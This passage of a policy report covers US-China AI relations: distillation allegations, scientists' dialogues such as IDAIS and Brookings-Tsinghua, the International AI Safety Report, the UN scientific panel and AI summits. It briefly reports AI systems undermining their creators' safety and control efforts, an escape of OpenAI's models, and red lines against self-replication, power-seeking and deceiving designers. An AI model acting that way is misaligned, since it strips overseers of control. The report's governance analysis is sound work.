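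On 8 September, three American security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called this practice, known as distillation, "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. But they acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, they objected to the misuse of accounts and attempts to get round the American companies' controls.

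China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and of trying to maintain a "monopoly in computing power and data". The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to discuss AI in the official dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold.

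The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its comparison with American companies is incomplete. Many Chinese models are open-weight, whereas American companies forbid customers to use their best models' answers to build competitors. The reply that Xinhua published does not address the alleged misuse of accounts. The American claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy is harder to establish than the claim that it happened. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one of several reasons for the developers' progress, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

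The American government's main concern is that abilities copied from American AI models will reach the Chinese armed forces, and there is evidence that some have. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These documents are better evidence of what researchers tried than of what the armed forces can use.

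The dispute makes cooperation harder because it confirms each side's suspicions. American officials can now argue that a Chinese partner would use a joint project to extract more, and Chinese officials can argue that American security warnings protect American companies' profits. If Ding is right about trust, joint work on complex systems will suffer most, while simple exchanges of information may survive.

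The dispute also weakens one argument against cooperation. If companies can already obtain billions of tokens by posing as ordinary customers, a shared procedure for reporting accidents would add almost nothing to what they can learn. Distillation may also spread abilities without their safeguards, since a model trained on another's answers to programming questions can learn to program without learning when to refuse. As Chinese developers copy more American abilities, the United States has more to gain from those developers knowing how to make their models safe.

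## Scientists' dialogues across borders

American and Chinese experts kept meeting while their governments argued about distillation. Most of these meetings are Track II dialogues, talks between unofficial experts from different countries, such as scientists, scholars and retired officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also attend in a private capacity. Nobody at either kind of meeting can commit a government to anything, so the talks matter only if they later affect what governments or laboratories do.

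### What unofficial talks can do

Scientists can learn useful information in unofficial talks and pass it on to their governments. For example, a Chinese professor might tell American colleagues how a Beijing laboratory tests its models, and they could then tell Washington. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials defended government talks for a similar reason, because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Information from unofficial talks needs checking, because a government can tell its experts what to say before they travel.

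Participants can also work out common concepts. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so two delegations can agree to discuss "AI safety" with different subjects in mind. In August 2024, a long-running dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, produced a shared glossary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the experts see where they understood the risks differently.

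Experts can test a proposal that would embarrass an official if the other side refused it. David Edelman of MIT, a former American official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about what the experts discuss and can take up some of it or none. Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that nuclear weapons should stay under human control. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests extending this principle to other strategic weapons and letting Track II experts begin identifying them.

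Personal contacts may help in a crisis. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, fears that governments will mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by accident, an American scientist who had known a Chinese government adviser for years could explain within hours what had gone wrong. But the adviser would need to trust the scientist, and have someone in government who would listen, before the accident happened.

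### Pugwash and the nuclear treaties

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. The eleven signatories included Joseph Rotblat and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had rejected Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939. Percy Bridgman signed too, which fits Jalloh's view that Bridgman objected only to duties that other people impose on scientists.

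Twenty-two scientists met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the conferences that followed took the village's name. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences with influencing several agreements, including the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but gives no evidence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista provides some in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), drawing on Soviet archives and interviews.

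In 1962 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating a nuclear test ban but could not agree on how to tell a secret underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviets saw inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without foreign staff. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered in a letter to President Kennedy to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections. The governments then left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

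The argument about missile defence took longer to have any effect. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviet participants found it odd to object to defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when the American defence secretary put it to him. Evangelista traces how Soviet scientists came to accept the argument after hearing it from Americans and repeated it to their own leaders, who signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972.

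The governments also had their own reasons. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout made both leaders want a test ban. By 1972 the Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and of doubtful value, and the United States was building a system that the Soviet government wanted to stop. Some Americans considered the conferences a trap, and in 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a staff study that treated them as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. The Soviet authorities did decide which of their scientists could attend, and those scientists seldom criticised Soviet policy in public.

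The black boxes are better evidence of Pugwash's influence than the argument against missile defence, because the proposal for a specific device went from a meeting to a leader's letter within three months. However, the treaty did not include them. The argument against missile defence did end up in a treaty, but Soviet planners could have reached it on their own by looking at their costs. Pugwash probably helped governments that already had some interest in an agreement. The Nobel committee divided the 1995 Peace Prize between Rotblat and the conferences for their efforts against nuclear weapons, and did not have to decide how much they had contributed to any treaty.

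Evangelista also explains why the same idea can fare differently in two countries. In the Soviet Union, few scientists could reach the leadership, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. In the United States, many scientists could get a hearing, but it took far more people to change policy. China today is closer to the Soviet case, so it matters whom the Chinese participants know.

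### Oxford and Beijing: stopping a dangerous system

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a deliberate attempt to do for AI what Pugwash did for nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full statement and lists its 19 signatories. The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to make developers of frontier models accept independent audits. They also called on developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

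The Oxford group also wanted red lines, meaning things that AI must not do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. A company could do this with a closed model but not with an open-weight one. The signatories did not explain how governments might solve this problem.

They had not defined the red lines either. A second meeting did so in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

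- be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

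Some of these rules forbid an ability, even if nobody uses it. A company that builds a model to find and fix software flaws could break the rule on cyberattacks if the model could also exploit those flaws by itself. The rule on self-improvement is looser. Leading companies now use AI for much of their research, but they can argue that they comply as long as staff approve the work and take part in it. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave the hardest decisions to whoever enforces the rules.

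The scientists proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Countries would register large training runs, an international audit would check each country's regulations, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems could not cross the red lines. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers report that officials were enthusiastic, but this is weak evidence of their support because officials are usually polite to guests.

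### Venice, Shanghai and London

A third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, discussed the institutions needed for enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. First, an international body would bring together national safety authorities, which would agree on minimum measures such as registering models and preparing for emergencies. Second, each developer would have to convince its own government that a system was safe. Third, new funds for independent work on safety and verification would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

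The second proposal, which is the most detailed, is for governments to set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Limited tests would be enough below the threshold, but above it the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the chance of harm is low. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The signatories thought tests alone give too coarse a picture of what a model can do. They also suggested that states give engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. This duty resembles a licence for the few people who approve a release, though it would apply to many more people.

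Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers. When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, it declared that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes this more urgent tone. The signatories again asked for safety assurance from developers and for red lines, but now wanted the red lines to be verifiable by outsiders. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards later.

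The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt with attacks that use AI. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. This threat gives governments a more immediate reason to cooperate than the risk of losing control of AI, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants criminals to be able to shut down its power stations.

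### What reached official texts

Several of these proposals later appeared in officially backed documents, though it is hard to show that the dialogues were the reason. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable. One was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. But Anthropic had published a similar policy in 2023, and the scientists in Venice acknowledged building on such policies.

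The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory used it to test 18 models. Lu Chaochao, a researcher there, had signed the Venice statement. The framework is the clearest case of the dialogues' ideas becoming a working procedure, because it shares both wording and people with the dialogues, but companies are not required to follow it.

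China's Global AI Governance Action Plan came out the same week. It includes emergency response, sharing of information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety tests between countries, all of which resemble proposals from Venice. Concordia AI's summary of the plan does not mention red lines on capabilities or safety cases, and according to the newsletter, it is unclear who will carry out the plan.

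Some official ideas predate the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments. China also began requiring companies to register public chatbots that summer.

The Venice signatories wanted experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xiao had recommended a similar channel that spring. But the escape of OpenAI's models in July could have persuaded officials to consider the idea without any help from scientists. No government or leading company is known to have adopted the most expensive proposal, to spend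 a third of research budgets on safety.

### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings and Tsinghua experts began meeting in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that two foundations have paid for the talks, which take place in neutral countries. A former under-secretary of defense has led the American side, and retired military officers can raise subjects that computer scientists may know little about.

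The topics have included loss of control, AI-assisted hacking, biological risks and measures to prevent misunderstandings. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest, without mutual trust. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, says some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others suddenly make progress.

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, more than four years after the unofficial dialogue began. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a Track II meeting in Thailand around the same time. Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda. Years of discussion among experts had not prevented this basic failure. Hass blames poor diplomatic preparation, which only the governments could have done. The episode still counts against the claim that Track II talks make official ones easier, at least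 when officials do not use the unofficial talks.

The participants may have had more influence in 2026. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai, of a state research academy in Beijing, called for the official talks to resume, according to Concordia AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a small American group's trip to China that spring to discuss loss of control. In May the two presidents agreed to restart the talks. Nobody outside the governments can tell whether the experts changed any minds or asked for what the leaders already wanted.

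Chinese experts also depend on their government's approval more than Americans do. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan argues that the main exchange should stay official, because a "green light from the top" lets people in China take part.

### Who is missing

Chinese companies have participated more in IDAIS than American ones. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. The only signatory then working at a leading American developer was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. This protects its independence,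 but the people who decide when to train new models have made no commitments to it.

Serving military officers are also missing from the dialogues, and the Beijing red lines do not cover ordinary battlefield AI, so ChatBIT would cross none of them. The Brookings talks discuss military uses, and Sisson and members of both delegations wrote about them in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. But a retired general cannot say what a serving one would do if an autonomous drone strayed over a border.

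None of the signatories of the first four statements listed an institution in Africa, Latin America or India. Edelman says people from poorer countries feel they are "receivers, not givers" of the rules for AI. Many of their governments may also have priorities other than safety. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a 2026 United Nations meeting on AI, governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A rule that shuts countries out of global markets unless they meet a safety standard would be hard on a government that cannot afford to test models.

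Critics who focus on present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers, have had little part in the dialogues. Their absence makes it easier for the participants to agree. Signing a statement on state surveillance would mean criticizing the government whose permission the Chinese participants need, and might also displease American agencies. The critics' absence also makes the signatories unrepresentative of AI researchers, few of whom name existential risk as their main worry.

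Scientists who take part in cross-border dialogues can face political attacks. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have both signed IDAIS statements, to discuss AI risks at a public event. According to Pekingnology, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States "set the global standard". In September 2026, Bessent himself met China's vice-premier for talks in New York.

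### Co-authors, visas and conferences

Formal dialogues involve a few dozen people. Far more Chinese and American researchers know each other because they have studied or written papers together. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of AI papers with both Chinese and American authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, although it grew only 2.1 percent in the last of those years. The total was about two and a half times that of the next largest pair, Britain and China. *Wired* later counted 134 such papers out of 4,497 at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025, so the number rose slightly while the share fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 percent. Cooperation has lasted through years of political hostility, but it has not kept up with the growth of the field. These figures cover all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety.

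Visa and travel restrictions make it harder for researchers to meet. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers whose universities have ties to the Chinese military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, though President Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome. NeurIPS added a second venue in Mexico City that year, partly because of visa problems. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets.

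Some limits on scientific cooperation between the United States and China have fair security reasons, but a rule that excludes scientists because of their university will also exclude those who study how to keep AI under control. When the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to cut off federal research money from scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions. Congress dropped the measure from the final defence bill after universities objected.

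In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it could not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. The list it gave authors was much broader than the law required and included major Chinese companies such as Huawei. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers from the 2026 conference when it assessed researchers. Within days NeurIPS apologised and corrected its legal mistake by limiting the rule to a much shorter list. Chinese researchers choosing where to send a paper now have to consider whether either government will object.

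## Shared scientific reports and research agendas

Researchers can write a report together even when they cannot easily attend one another's conferences. Several international groups now do this for AI, collecting the published evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, and trying to describe it in terms that experts from rival countries accept.

An American and a Chinese official might disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models. If both accept the same account of how easily users can remove a model's safeguards, they can debate the restriction without first arguing about the facts. Each can also cite the account at home without seeming to repeat the other side's claims. For example, China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report had highlighted China's AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. The coverage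 was selective, but praising one part of a report makes it harder to dismiss the rest.

### How governments approve climate science

The best-known shared assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up through two United Nations agencies in 1988. Scientists write long chapters based on published research. Governments then meet to approve a short summary line by line, and everyone present has to accept the wording. The lead authors attend and can reject changes that contradict their chapters.

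The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its member governments a stake in its conclusions by having them approve the summaries of its reports. In 2021 all 195 governments, including the large oil exporters, approved a statement that people had unequivocally warmed the planet. After that, their diplomats could not easily dispute it.

But governments can remove text they dislike. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a lead author in 2014, complained that they had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. The material stayed in the full chapters, which few politicians read. Governments can also approve a summary and later refuse to endorse the report. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" a report whose summary they had accepted two months earlier.

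The process is also slow. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says each cycle of climate assessment takes six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review. If AI experts had started such a cycle when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, they would have finished around the end of 2025 at the earliest.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a political council could review the scientists' annual report and add footnotes. A government would have to state its disagreement publicly, next to the passage it disputed. This seems better than letting it delete the passage, though a few powerful governments could fill the report with footnotes excusing themselves. The two main international assessments of AI have let their authors decide what the text says.

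### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

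More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an expert advisory panel. For the second edition, 29 countries each nominated a member of that panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In all, more than 100 experts contributed. The nominees can only advise. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations.

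China nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, although it had backed the first edition. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more broadly rather than objecting to the findings. American companies still took part, and Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reviewers.

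Under the climate panel's rules, a government that refused to approve the summary could have delayed it or bargained for changes. The authors control the Safety Report, so the American refusal could not delay it. But officials in Washington can more easily ignore a report their government never accepted.

### What the 2026 edition found

The International AI Safety Report is meant to help governments with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

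Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from its widespread use across society. They report that an AI agent in one competition found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they cannot tell whether cyberattackers or defenders will gain more. They find no effect on total employment, but signs of falling demand for people starting out in some occupations, such as writing. They also report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

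The International AI Safety Report 2026 is most critical of safety testing. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures were voluntary. Since every safeguard sometimes fails, the report favours using several at once.

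The second edition covers less than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the United Nations was setting up a panel to consider the wider effects of AI.

### The United Nations panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel. They serve as individuals, so two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote, alongside two experts from China. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

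The United Nations panel first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

They gave much more attention than the Safety Report did to who gains from AI and who is left out. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Language is another barrier. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

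The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence about which ones work. It also declined to draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or how much AI increases the likelihood of a deliberately created pandemic.

Journalists at the launch kept asking for recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, one asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommending policy would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide the evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in both Washington and Beijing because it avoided policy.

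Another journalist objected that climate scientists had described their problem for decades without getting enough action. Bengio answered that panel members can campaign as individuals, and that states discuss policy in a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and that the political wrangling over the climate panel's summary had shown this to some extent. Keeping the two apart is sensible, but the AI panel did not do so perfectly, since its members called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists, which comes close to recommending one.

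### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel also published no declarations of its members' interests. The researchers say these omissions are a reason for fuller disclosure, not evidence of improper influence. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

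The missing declarations matter because some members have close ties to the industry. Silvio Savarese, for instance, has led AI research at the software company Salesforce. Excluding such people would make the panel less informed, because they know things that academics do not. But readers should be able to check who might profit from a conclusion, as they can with the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests.

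Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. The members state that they had full discretion over the content, but governments had already limited the subject by excluding military AI in the General Assembly's resolution. The panel therefore could not consider ChatBIT or the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Their third complaint is that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems while relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can finish doubles every four to seven months. This example is weaker than it looks because the panel cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for such measurements, although METR needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. Nobody outside the companies can fully avoid this dependence,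 so the panel should at least say which of its figures come from a developer.

The Safety Report deserves similar scrutiny because the British government commissioned it and that government's own AI testing institute runs its secretariat. The institute has an obvious interest in the report concluding that AI models need more testing. That conclusion may well be correct, and reviewers from many countries saw the drafts, but a secretariat backed by several governments would be easier to defend.

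### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore invited scientists to agree on what AI safety researchers should study next. The resulting Singapore Consensus divided the field into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, contains the new list.

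More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and from a research academy under the Chinese government. No contributor listed an affiliation with an American government body or with Moonshot AI, which makes the leading open-weight model.

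The second edition added societal resilience as a fourth area of research. The contributors had concluded from the growing number of incidents that developers cannot prevent all harm, so society must also prepare for failures. This research could help hospitals and power companies fix software flaws faster, or help firms that make DNA to order recognise customers trying to build a dangerous virus. It is especially useful against misuse of open-weight models because it does not depend on a model's safeguards staying in place.

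The contributors also wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for managing them. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that books flights, for example, does not need to read its user's medical records.

### What agreement on priorities costs

Bengio and colleagues say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". The agreement itself put companies at little or no competitive disadvantage, because the contributors spoke as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. That probably helps explain why people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba took part, although nobody from those companies had signed the first four IDAIS statements, whose demands were much greater.

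Carrying out the agenda could involve more risk. One of its priorities is to develop harder tests of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues had rated such tests among the worse subjects for cooperation between rivals. A company could therefore agree that better hacking tests are urgent and still refuse to share its own. Methods for tracing where a harmful model came from would be easier to share.

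A long list also lets people avoid hard choices. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers and agrees that hacking tests, tamper-resistant models and the monitoring of agents are all urgent. The company gives something up only when it moves five people from one project to another, or takes them off its next product.

The contributors hoped their list would inform research funding, but no government or company is known to have set up a large fund for the Singapore priorities. The nearest example is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that Britain's AI Security Institute launched with partners in July 2025. It began with about £15 million and its own research agenda. By comparison, Bengio and colleagues expected total investment in AI in 2026 to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

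Research funding would not solve every problem on the list. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. To stop AI systems from producing images of child sexual abuse, for example, developers mainly need to adopt common standards and methods that already exist. If a company leaves out a known safeguard to save money, a stronger incentive would help more than further research.

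### How quickly the evidence dates

The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so its estimate of the length of programming tasks that AI agents can finish is already far out of date. The UN panel's figures ran only to May. Such figures change quickly. The panel reported that the best score on a test that experts had designed to be too hard for AI rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months.

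Faster publication helps. The Safety Report had two interim updates between its first and second editions, and the UN panel plans short briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports. But speed leaves less time for checking. Ressa said the UN panel wrote its report in about a month and a half. The report's reference list includes the 2026 Safety Report twice, under different numbers. This error is harmless, but a rushed panel could make a more serious one.

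Some findings last longer than others. A model's score on a programming test may be obsolete in three months, but it will always be true that published model weights cannot be withdrawn. Forecasts also date quickly if they give a single prediction. The Safety Report avoids this by using four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. A minister who reads it a year late can at least see which scenario is closest to what has happened.

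### What a consensus can hide

At the launch of the UN report, Ressa called its contents the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the members had included only what they could all agree on. That makes the warnings more credible, since none of the experts, who come from 37 countries, blocked them. But readers cannot tell how many members wanted to go further, or whether some thought the warnings too strong. The members also state that none of them has to endorse every point.

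Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. The climate panel already states its confidence, using "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent, so ministers should all read these words the same way. Such figures would suit AI forecasts less well where nobody has enough data to estimate a chance, and a short account of why experts disagree would then be more honest than a number.

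The Safety Report's contributors disagree a good deal. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many predictions about superintelligence, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The report describes some disputes, such as economists' disagreement over jobs. Naming who holds which view would show readers how wide the disagreement is, but it might also discourage advisers whose employers or governments dislike their opinions.

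### The same experts on several panels

The Safety Report reviews the evidence on the newest risks, the UN panel covers wider effects and gives poorer countries more of a voice, and the Singapore Consensus lists what to study next. The three projects have many people in common. Bengio leads or helps to lead all three. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the Safety Report and sit on the UN panel, and Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell worked on both the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

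Agreement among the reports is not independent confirmation, because the UN panel used the Safety Report as a source, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both in a single note. A mistake in the Safety Report could easily spread to the others and look better supported each time. Repetition is still useful, because an official who ignores a British-backed report may read one from the UN.

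The common language appears to be spreading. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 meeting where policy experts noted that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. Participants also discussed California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which draw partly on the Safety Report. These are anonymous remarks from one meeting. Still, shared categories would make Chinese and Californian incident reports easier to compare, even though the American government has endorsed neither the 2026 Safety Report nor the UN panel. Chinese and Californian officials might still judge the same incident differently.

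## Summits, safety institutes and treaties

Governments that accept the same evidence about AI can still disagree about what to do, and few want to give up any freedom of action. Since 2023 they have used four kinds of arrangement, which differ mainly in whom they bind and who checks compliance.

| Arrangement | Example | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No one in law | Shared aims | No one |
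| Voluntary company commitment | Seoul commitments, 2024 | The companies, by their own word | Publishing and following a safety framework | Outside researchers, journalists and legislators, if they choose to |
| Technical network | Ten-member network of AI safety institutes | No one | Sharing methods and comparing results | The institutes, by repeating one another's tests |
| Treaty | Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Adopting laws or other measures | National oversight bodies and the other member states |

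### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, leading companies and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

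South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a model's risks would count as severe. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement.

France named the third summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and gave more time to jobs, energy use and public access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

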